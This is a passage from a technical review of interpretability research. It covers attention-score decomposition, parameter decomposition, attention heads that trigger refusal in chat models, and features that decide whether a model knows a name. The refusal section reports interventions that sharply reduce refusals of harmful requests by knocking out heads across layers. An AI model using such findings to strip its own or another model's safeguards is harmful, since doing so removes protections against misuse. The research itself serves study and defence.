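The QK matrix defines the channels through which other components can affect a head's attention, while the activations determine which of them are in use on a given prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, combined the two. The singular value decomposition of W_QK turns an attention score into a sum:

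score(i, j) = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) sₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

(This leaves out bias terms and the division by √d.) Each term is large only if the receiving position i has a strong signal along uₖ and the attended position j has one along vₖ. GPT-2 small has 64 terms per head. Franco and Crovella found the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less and set it aside as noise. When a head put most of its attention on one token, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three.

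The remaining terms varied by head. The inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six, and the previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one. Duplicate-token head 3.0, which has to compare whole tokens, used a broad set. This makes it more plausible that matching tokens takes many directions, and that this is why Merullo and colleagues found no outlier for induction.

Franco and Crovella then looked for earlier heads that had written along the remaining directions, and traced the name-choice circuit back from the name movers. When they kept only the most frequent connections, 52 percent of the heads they found were in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and they recovered 69 percent of that circuit's heads. The two circuits differ partly because Franco and Crovella followed the signals that mark the right name as a place to attend, which Wang and colleagues had not traced. They found that heads add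 these signals very early in the model. Removing the signal on a traced connection almost always made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it generally made the model better.

A later version, ACC++, comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. It explains one head's attention to one token at a time:

1. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components, and splits each output along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. Every pair of component and direction is a candidate signal.
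2. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, which takes account of competition from other tokens.
3. It removes candidates from the calculation, largest contribution first, until the weight falls below a threshold. At the 15th token of a name-choice prompt, the threshold is 2.5/15, or about 0.17.
4. It repeats the procedure for the heads that supplied the removed signals.

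The method keeps earlier removals in place as it makes new ones, so it can detect some of the redundancy that ablating one head at a time misses. If two heads supply the same signal, removing one may leave the attention weight above the threshold, and the method then removes the other. But removing a different set of signals might also bring the weight below the threshold, so the circuit it reports may not be the only one that meets the criterion.

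RoPE normally requires a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. ACC++ keeps one matrix and applies the rotation to the stream vectors instead. The scores stay exact if the query and key weights have full rank, and Franco and colleagues checked that the matrices in their models meet this condition. However, the channels are harder to interpret because the direction of the original stream that feeds a given channel now changes with position.

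On the name-choice task, the average ACC++ circuit had 154 connections in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 639 and 7,086 for its predecessor, ACC. Most signals used a single direction. Franco and colleagues had one language model describe each signal and another judge whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. By this test, 63 percent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. This test is fairly lenient, because a description has to do better than chance but need not be complete. ACC++ can also record that an MLP wrote a signal, but it does not trace what caused the MLP to do so.

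### Different circuits for different prompts

Wang and colleagues described one circuit for all their prompts, whereas ACC++ produces a circuit for each prompt. Franco and colleagues could therefore group prompts by how many connections and directions their circuits share. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on the template's wording, such as sentences beginning with "While" or "Then".

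Name mover 9.9 has the same role in both GPT-2 families but receives different signals. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token. When the correct name comes first, the descriptions are vaguer and refer to repeated or parallel structures.

Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms for finding the name. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The summaries of the signals reaching head 9.9 at the last token have a negative cosine similarity between the two families, so they point in roughly opposite directions. That could be one position channel with its sign reversed, as happened with component 8.10.1, which would be a different value of the same signal rather than a different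 mechanism. A reversed sign cannot explain the whole difference, though, because the grouping depends on which connections are present, not on their sign.

Franco and colleagues also compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and only then by language. The distance between two languages' circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with the grammatical distance between the languages. The researchers call this result suggestive because there are only six pairs of languages.

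### Parameter decomposition

Singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, even if the network's mechanisms are not perpendicular. Suppose that a matrix is the sum of two mechanisms of strength 1, which read perpendicular directions but write along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The decomposition returns two components with strengths of about 1.26 and 0.63, neither of which is one of the original mechanisms. The first responds equally to both mechanisms' inputs and writes halfway between their outputs, and the second writes along the difference. The method also returns at most 64 components for a head of size 64, even if the head does more than 64 things.

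Parameter decomposition drops both restrictions. It too writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts that read one direction and write another, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Infinitely many sums then give the same matrix, so something else has to select among them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) select by how the model behaves when parts are missing. Their method, VPD, trains the parts to meet four conditions:

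- Together they add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- The rest can be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

For the third condition, a search algorithm tries to find the combination of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal does the most damage, and training then adjusts the parts to withstand that removal. Removing all these parts at once would be an easier test, but two parts with opposite effects could pass it by cancelling each other.

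Earlier methods of this kind had worked on toy models and on a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. When they varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is encouraging for identifiability because the method did not keep splitting the model into finer parts when more were available, but it does not show that separate runs find the same parts.

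The attention-layer results are the most relevant to gates. An attention score becomes a sum over pairs of one query part and one key part, so a researcher can look for the pairs that open a gate. In the model's second attention layer, one query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key part responds to "it". Together they make heads attend from the verb to "it". The query part responds to nearly all such verbs, but it usually affects the output only if "it", "there" or "here" came before. This is a learned gate with a readable but crude condition, since it also opens for an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

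Most of the query and key parts in this layer have weights in several heads. One pair, active on nearly every token, makes heads attend to recent tokens. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no visible effect. This supports Bushnaq and colleagues' view that a single head can be the wrong unit of analysis.

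Two things weaken the evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues use the size of the weights to show how much of each part lies in each head, but doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights changes those sizes without changing what the head does. The strength of a query–key pair stays the same under this rescaling. The training conditions also favour parts that span heads, because a part shared by six heads counts as one part instead of six. If the heads always act together, six separate parts would predict the same behaviour as the shared part, but with a longer description.

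The decomposition matches the original model less closely when more of its parts are removed. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With the unnecessary parts weakened at random, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27 percent of its training. With only the parts marked as necessary, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12 percent. These gaps are large enough that the decomposition may be missing much of what the model learned.

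The results are worse under a search for damaging combinations of the parts marked as unnecessary. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so some combinations of these parts can still severely disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim complete resistance to such attacks, and they argue that it would not necessarily be desirable. Other researchers avoid part of the difficulty by training models in which most weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to untangle.

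## Attention heads that trigger refusal in chat models

Composition scores need a known starting point and have worked best in small models, so for larger ones many researchers have gone back to interventions on activations. One behaviour they study in this way is refusal. A chat model is a language model with further training, called post-training, that teaches it to answer as an assistant and to decline some requests. (Models also decline when they lack the knowledge to answer, which the next section covers.)

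In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Greg Frank (not the Frank of the working-memory studies) claims to have found attention heads that turn the detection of a sensitive topic into a refusal. On this account, a middle-layer head reads from the residual stream that the topic is sensitive and triggers later heads that push the output toward refusal. Frank calls the first head a gate and the later ones amplifiers, but "trigger" is a safer name for the first because the experiments don't establish what it controls. Frank also claims less in the latest version of the paper, from October 2026, than in earlier ones.

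### Why a topic probe settles nothing

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to recognise some property of the input. A companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), trained probes to distinguish 24 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China from 24 matched questions on other topics. In all nine models, the probes classified every question correctly at every layer tested. This does not show that the models have a special mechanism for recognising political content, because probes also separated food from technology perfectly, and in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, they still reached 100 percent from layer 3 onward after Frank had shuffled the labels at random.

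The reason is that an activation in Qwen3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies these by weights w, adds up the results and looks at the sign. To classify all 48 questions correctly, it is enough to find weights with

w · xᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 48

where xᵢ is the activation for question i and yᵢ is 1 or −1. That makes 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the activations are linearly independent, there are infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels.

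A probe tells us more when it is tested on topics absent from its training. Frank trained probes on five political topics and tested them on the sixth, rotating through all six. Eight models scored between 93.8 and 100 percent at their best layer. With shuffled labels, probes scored about 50 percent on questions left out of training. The models therefore represent something like general political sensitivity, although the test sets were tiny (two to eight questions) and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, the average over the middle and later layers was 78.8 percent, compared with 94.8 percent at the best layer.

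Even a good result on new topics shows only that the information is present, not that the model acts on it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examines why Sarvam-30B, a multilingual model for Indian languages, refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in English. It reports that the model represents harm along nearly the same direction in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in layer 11, so the gap in refusals must arise after detection. In a forum comment, Frank gives the example of Yi-1.5-9B, which does not censor politically sensitive topics even though a probe detects their sensitivity. This example is weaker evidence because the companion study excluded the model from its main results over problems with the data.

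### Three rankings of one head

To look for the step after detection, Frank compared prompts such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with matched control prompts such as "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" In Qwen3-8B, three methods ranked head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17) very differently.

| Method | What it measures | Rank of L17.H17 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | What the head itself adds to the logits of refusal words, compared with the control | below 150th |
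| Ablation | How much likelier the control's answer becomes without one topic-related direction in the head's output | 6th |
| Activation patching | How the probability of a fixed continuation changes when the head's output comes from the other prompt | 1st |

Direct logit attribution misses a head that works through other heads, as it missed the name head in the invented network of the first section. L17.H17 accounts for less than 1 percent of the total. Over 120 political prompts, its average direct contribution to refusal was −0.041, compared with 0.168 for L22.H7, the leading amplifier. The direct effect of L17.H17 was therefore very slightly against refusal.

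Ablation also measures a head's effect through later components, so a trigger should rank higher than it does under attribution. Suppose a trigger directly adds 0.1 to a refusal score, and five later heads add 1.0 each, of which 0.1 depends on the trigger. Another 40 heads add 0.2 each, independently of the trigger. Attribution ranks the trigger behind all 45 other heads. Removing the trigger lowers the score by 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6, while removing one of the five later heads lowers it by 1.0 and removing one of the 40 others lowers it by 0.2. Ablation therefore ranks the trigger sixth.

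This arithmetic does not explain why patching ranks L17.H17 first. One possible reason is that Frank's ablation removes a single direction from the head's output, whereas patching replaces the whole output, including anything that other directions carry. The scoring rule also affects the ranking. Frank patched in both directions, measuring necessity on the sensitive prompt and sufficiency on the control, then multiplied the two scores, counting negative scores as zero. A head with scores of 3 and 0 therefore gets 0 and ranks below a head with scores of 1 and 1, which gets 1.

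Frank also patched only ten of the model's more than a thousand heads, so the head that ranked first might not rank first among all of them. Patching alone cannot show that a head is a trigger, since it gave the same result for the name head and the copy head in the invented network.

The effect is also very small. Patching L17.H17 closed 1.1 percent of the gap between the two prompts, while patching the name head in the invented network closed all of it. An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes*, still on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a p-value below 0.001 for patching, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

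It is also unclear how much of this small effect concerns refusal. Tiananmen Square and the Berlin Wall differ in more than political sensitivity, so a head that only passed on which event the question was about could also change the probability of a continuation. Frank acknowledges that the controls may not match perfectly. Qwen3-8B also refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts by the automated count, and 8 of those were about Tiananmen. In a separate run, two human raters marked 22 and 44 answers as refusals, but by all three counts the model answered most of the questions. The average patching effect therefore comes largely from prompts the model did not refuse.

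Frank identified the head on 24 pairs of prompts and confirmed it on two other sets, with 32 and 120 pairs, which supports the finding. The three leading amplifiers were also the same in all three sets.

### Switching off the trigger

If L17.H17 triggers the later heads, they should contribute less to refusal when it is removed. Frank knocked it out and measured the contributions of six later heads, five of which depended on it. This is the most direct evidence that L17.H17 triggers later heads, because attribution and patching scores measure each head separately and do not show a connection between two heads.

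Frank reports on the forum that removing L17.H17, the supposed trigger, reduces the amplifiers' contribution by 5 to 26 percent, so they keep at least 74 percent of it. L17.H17 therefore looks more like one of several inputs to these later heads than a switch that turns them on. In the two-register network, by contrast, changing the instruction in a step's keys moved attention away from that step in every test case.

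Knocking out any head changes the residual stream that later heads read, which might itself cause some reduction. Frank therefore included a control with randomly chosen heads, but on only 20 pairs of prompts. A control this small supports the larger reductions more than those near 5 percent.

The knockout also does not show whether L17.H17 is a gate that acts on the amplifiers through their queries or keys, or a carrier that feeds their values. Path patching could distinguish the two, but it is not among Frank's four methods, none of which identifies the connection from the weights.

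Frank ran all four methods on two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In both, an earlier head again affected most of the later heads tested, though only partly. The candidate triggers were in different positions, L13.H7 in Phi-4-mini and L13.H2 in Gemma-2-2B.

A weaker signal in later heads might not change what the model writes. Frank states on the forum that refusals in Qwen3-8B drop when L17.H17 is set to zero, but the latest version of the paper reports no test of this. It does report a test of refusals in Phi-4-mini on harmful requests, with 33 responses per condition labeled by human raters who did not know the condition. The intact model refused all 33. It refused 32 when the intervention covered only the candidate trigger, and 30 when it covered five heads in the same layer. Refusals fell a great deal only when the intervention covered heads in several layers,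 to 8 with ten heads and to 14 with 26 heads. So refusal in Phi-4-mini does depend on this kind of signal, but the experiment found no clear effect from the candidate trigger alone.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found little effect from single heads. For prompts that a model refused, the study replaced one head's output at the last token with that head's output on a prompt the model answered. For harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, the most effective heads changed the decision in 3 of 49 cases. For harmful requests, patching 15 heads changed none of 10. The study concludes that refusal depends on distributed circuits that vary by task. This fits the Phi-4-mini result, although patching only the last position would miss a signal that later layers collect from earlier positions.

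### The search in twelve models

Frank extended the search to nine more models, using patching and ablation but not all four methods. The table shows each model's highest-ranked head by each method, starting with the three fully analysed models. The patching effect is necessity as a share of the gap between the prompts, and the ablation effect is in nats per token.

| Model | Parameters | Top head by patching | Effect | Top head by ablation | Effect |
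|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2B | L13.H2 | 8.4% | L13.H2 | 1.015 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | L13.H7 | 3.4% | L13.H7 | 1.422 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | L17.H17 | 1.1% | L22.H7 | 0.137 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | L27.H1 | 3.0% | L23.H15 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | L25.H1 | 2.4% | L18.H15 | 0.906 |
| Mistral-7B | 7B | L31.H22 | 1.0% | L31.H25 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9B | L38.H14 | 1.9% | L24.H7 | 0.129 |
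| GLM-Z1-9B | 9B | L19.H23 | 4.7% | L19.H23 | 0.110 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | L38.H25 | 2.6% | L24.H15 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | L56.H3 | 3.2% | L56.H3 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | L26.H40 | 2.0% | L23.H48 | 0.382 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | L79.H11 | 1.3% | L77.H5 | 0.016 |

The earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes* states that patching detects the same motif in all twelve models. In the latest version, Frank claims only that the search finds candidates in the nine additional models, without showing that they do the same job. The weaker claim is right because every such search produces a highest-ranked head, so finding one in each model is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

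Frank also used a looser rule to choose the patching candidate than in the main analysis, adding the necessity and sufficiency scores instead of multiplying them. A head with scores of 3 and 0 therefore ranks above one with scores of 1 and 1, whereas multiplying would reverse the order.

Some candidates are too late in the model to trigger other heads. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so a head can only influence heads in later layers. Qwen2.5-72B's candidate is in layer 79, which Frank places at 99 percent of the model's depth. Since the numbering starts at 0, this implies that the model has 80 layers and the candidate is in the last one. The candidates in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B also appear to be in the last layer, if those models have the usual 32 and 28 layers. A head there can affect the MLP in its own layer and the logits, but it can influence attention only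 through the tokens the model goes on to produce.

In Qwen3-8B, the trigger found by patching is five layers before the amplifier that ablation ranks first. If the two methods separated triggers from amplifiers in general, the patching candidate should usually be in the earlier layer. But of the seven other models in which the methods pick different heads, six have the patching candidate in the later layer, and Mistral-7B has both heads in the same layer. The patching search may therefore be finding heads near the output that write part of the answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the candidate also depended on the sample, changing from L13.H18 with 16 prompt pairs to L27.H1 with 120.

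Chu, Sun and Weng (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026) give another reason to doubt the late-layer candidates. In six models, including chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found heads that detect harmful content, mainly in the early and middle layers. Frank's candidates in those two models are in layers 31 and 25.

### Does ablation stop working at scale?

The earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes* also states that ablating a head has up to 58 times less effect at 72 billion parameters, and that only patching is reliable for large models. The figure of 58 matches the comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, where the ablation effect falls from 0.906 to 0.016, a factor of about 57 with these rounded values. The patching effect falls only from 2.4 to 1.3 percent.

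That is the most extreme of four comparisons within model families. The ablation effect falls by a factor of about 17 from Phi-4-mini to Phi-4, 8 from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, and 1.3 from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B. In the two Llama models, which come from different releases, the effect is instead about ten times as large at 70 billion parameters as at 3 billion. Mistral-7B has an even smaller ablation effect than Qwen2.5-72B, so size is clearly not the only factor.

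There may be a real difference between the methods. If a larger model uses more heads for the same job, removing one should matter less, especially if others can compensate. But this should also weaken the effect of patching a single head, and that effect does fall in three of the four families. The two columns also use different units, since a patching effect is a share of the gap between the prompts and an ablation effect is an absolute change in nats. If the gap is smaller in a larger model, the ablation effect may shrink even though the head's share of the gap stays the same. Expressing both effects as shares of the gap would give a fairer comparison.

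The patching effect is between 1.0 and 8.4 percent across all twelve models, so patching gives a signal at every size. But the only evidence that a trigger causes this signal comes from knockout tests on three models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Other accounts of refusal

Frank worked alone and published the code, but no other group appears to have tested the same heads. The closest independent support comes from Chu and colleagues, who tested the same two-stage idea with groups of heads. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request about making a bomb and the same request about making a model. They defined detection heads as those that attend from the last input token to the harmful word much more than to its harmless replacement. They defined refusal heads by what the heads write into the residual stream while the model generates a refusal.

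Zeroing up to 5 percent of heads, starting with the strongest detectors, sharply reduced the refusal heads' contribution. Zeroing the same number of random heads hardly changed it, on average over ten draws. Chu and colleagues then patched the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts and measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution this explained.

| Model | Harmless output into harmful prompt | Harmful output into harmless prompt |
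|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

Patching carries a lower risk of general damage than replacing head outputs with zeros. Chu and colleagues argue that patching was necessary because the ablation result could have come from a shared cause further upstream. This is not quite right, since a shared cause would not make the refusal heads respond to a change in the detection heads alone.

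This is good evidence that, in five of the six models, heads that attend to harmful words influence heads that write refusals. The percentages are much larger than Frank's, but they measure the effect of whole groups of heads on other heads, not on the output. They support the idea of a trigger stage, but not of a single trigger head. In LLaMA-3-8B the connection is weak in both directions, and Chu and colleagues suggest that the route there is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads.

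They also found that removing certain MLP neurons weakened the refusal heads even more than removing detection heads did. This suggests that the mechanism includes a part Frank has not broken down into components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how post-training methods shape refusal, calls circuits "MLP-dominant" when their causally important components are MLP blocks rather than attention heads.

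Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, argue for such an account on the basis of 18 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. They read a refusal score from the residual vector h at any point in the network:

R(h) = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words)

The contribution of an attention layer or MLP is the change in R when its output is added. Its average contribution on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones measures how selectively it promotes refusal. By this measure, MLPs contributed more than attention in all 18 post-trained models. Across the 18 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training increased the MLPs' contribution in every pair and attention's in 12. It also shifted the MLPs' contribution to later layers. The final quarter of the network supplied a median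 of 23 percent of their positive contribution before post-training and 64 percent after. Probes recognised harmful prompts about as well in the base models as in the post-trained ones, which again suggests that post-training changes what happens after detection.

Like direct logit attribution, the refusal score misses effects that pass through later layers, so these figures do not rule out a head like L17.H17. Interventions by Weng and colleagues suggest that attention acts before the MLPs. Patching early attention changed the final refusal score, and resetting the later MLPs to their original outputs removed much more of that change than resetting later attention did.

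In both accounts, therefore, attention passes on the detected content, but they differ on what turns it into a refusal. Frank's amplifiers are attention heads, but the search ranked only heads, so it could not have found an MLP. The 74 percent or more that the amplifiers in Qwen3-8B retain without L17.H17 could come from MLPs, other heads or both. Path patching from L17.H17 to the later heads and MLPs separately would show which of them pass on its signal.

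## How models decide whether they know a name

Chat models decline some questions because they lack the facts. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". When the user asks about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, it apologises and says it can't find a definite record of him. But when it only has to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". Training on ordinary text rewards such guesses, because a sport usually follows those words. Post-training then has to teach the model to decline when it lacks the knowledge.

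In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) propose that Claude has a gate that makes it decline to answer by default. When a name is familiar, features that respond to it switch this default off, and the model answers. Earlier work had found similar features in smaller open models.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for the features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of learned directions:

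x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

Here b is a fixed vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is the feature's activation, which is 0 unless its input exceeds a threshold. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately with few active features, and many of its features respond to something recognisable.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked at the last token of each name for features that separated the two groups in all four categories. The features that did this best were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the top known-name feature was active on "Yellow Submarine", and the top unknown-name feature was active on "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan".

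To test whether these features affect abstention, they steered the model by adding a large multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the instruction. On 100 questions about unknown names, steering with the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. Steering with the known-name feature made it abstain slightly less often than usual. Abstention also fell a lot when they altered the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have used a distinction already present in that model.

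The features also affected attention. Some later heads, which move facts about a name to the last position, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature at the end of a name reduced this attention even when the name was known, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features act through the heads' keys, which would make this a gate by key composition. But steering also changes what every later layer computes at that position, so path patching into the keys alone would test this suggestion better.

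There may therefore be two gates, one that controls whether the model abstains and another that controls whether it retrieves facts about the name.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features present in an activation but does not show how one feature affects another, because the MLPs in between are nonlinear. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and approximates its output, but it has a wider layer in which few units are active at once, and these units are its features.

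Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature contribute to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later one. With aᵏ for the feature activations in layer k, the imitation of the MLP in layer l is

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec(k→l) aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l

Replacing all the MLPs with these imitations gives a replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues built one for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely replacement models matched a smaller, 18-layer model. On prompts that the 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token half the time.

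To study one prompt, the researchers close the remaining gap by adding error terms, each of which is the difference between an MLP's real output and its imitation. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. The result has exactly the same output as the original model, and the input to any feature t is now a plain sum:

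input to t = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

The sum runs over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms (for the last two, aₛ is 1). The weight wₛₜ combines every linear path from s to t, through attention heads and along the residual stream. In an attribution graph, each term of such a sum is an arrow. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20 percent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

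The error terms guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. A feature that can write to all later layers might also reproduce in one step what the model does in several steps. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### Jordan, Batkin and Karpathy

In the graph for the Batkin question, features active in almost any conversation with the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. The name's tokens activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. Features related to sport push toward naming a sport, but the push toward an apology is stronger.

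In the graph for the Jordan question, features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which have negative weights to the "can't answer" group. These weights weaken or deactivate that group, so the model can name the sport.

Claude also gets some names wrong. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features weakly active on this question. Invented numbers show how even a weak signal could have this effect, if a "can't answer" feature needs an input above 1 to become active:

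| Input to a "can't answer" feature | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the assistant | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "Unknown name" features | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Known answer" features | 0 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Total | 5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Activation | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The "known answer" features subtract from the signal instead of multiplying it, but together with the threshold they work as a gate. On this account, the gate responds to a familiar name, whether or not the model knows the particular fact. When asked about a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude abstained, and no "known answer" features were active.

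Lindsey and colleagues changed the features and observed Claude's answers:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | "known answer" features raised | a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Batson | "known answer" features raised | a made-up answer |
| Jordan | "known answer" features lowered | sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Karpathy | "known answer" features lowered a lot | abstains |
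| Jordan | "unknown name" features raised | does not abstain |

The first four results fit the proposed gate. The last does not fit well, because a strong enough "unknown name" signal should reactivate the "can't answer" features. Interesting effects also required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

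Some agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic, because the procedure holds features at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method's graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so we can't trace a route back past one.

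### Why a head attends where it does

For anyone looking for gates, the graph's largest gap is that it freezes the attention patterns. When a name is familiar, attention heads have to carry that information from the name to the position where the answer begins. The graph shows what the heads move (their OV matrices), but not why they attend to the name (their QK matrices). Ferrando and colleagues found that this attention depends on whether the name is familiar to Gemma. If Claude works similarly, part of its gate is in the attention patterns that the graph leaves unexplained.

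Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting the attention score into pairs of features. They train an SAE on the residual stream in each layer and write both vectors in the score as sums of features. With m for features at position i, which receives, and n for features at position j, to which the head may attend,

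score(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ aₙ (dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ) + terms with a bias or an error

(This again leaves out the division by √d.) Each product gives the effect of pairing one query feature with one key feature. Franco and colleagues split the same score along the singular directions of the QK matrix. SAE features are easier to label than those directions because they come with examples of text that activate them.

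Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given arrow. For features s and t in adjacent layers, Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's share as

share of head h = aₛ aₜ (dₜᵀ W_OV dₛ) A(i, j)

using that head's own OV matrix and attention weight. They restrict arrows to adjacent layers because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with distance. As a result, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so those arrows may hold only for the prompt at hand.

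In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", or "No" when the prompt says red instead of yellow. Tracing either answer back leads to features at "banana", many of them general features for nouns. These features differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers.

Two sets of attention heads respond to whether a colour fits "banana". The concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, because the pair of yellow and banana features raises their attention score and the pair of red and banana features lowers it. The discordance heads have the signs reversed, so they attend to "banana" when the colour does not fit. The concordance heads' output activates a feature for plausible properties, and the discordance heads' output activates one for statements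 that do not fit. Both sets read from the same word, and the QK matrices determine which set moves its information.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues lowered a "yellow" feature and raised a "red" one only in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Like path patching, this isolates the effect on the gate. The weights also provide some support independent of the SAE, since the eigenvalues of the QK matrices are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. The same heads also distinguished the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23.

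The method explains scores before the softmax, so a researcher still has to compare positions by hand to see why one got more attention. Error terms also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice example, heads attended to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but error terms hid most of what had activated that feature. Kamath and colleagues did not publish an analysis of the known-name question, so it is still unclear why Claude's heads attend to a familiar name. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to split query-key interactions in large language models into readable components.

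### Tests on open models

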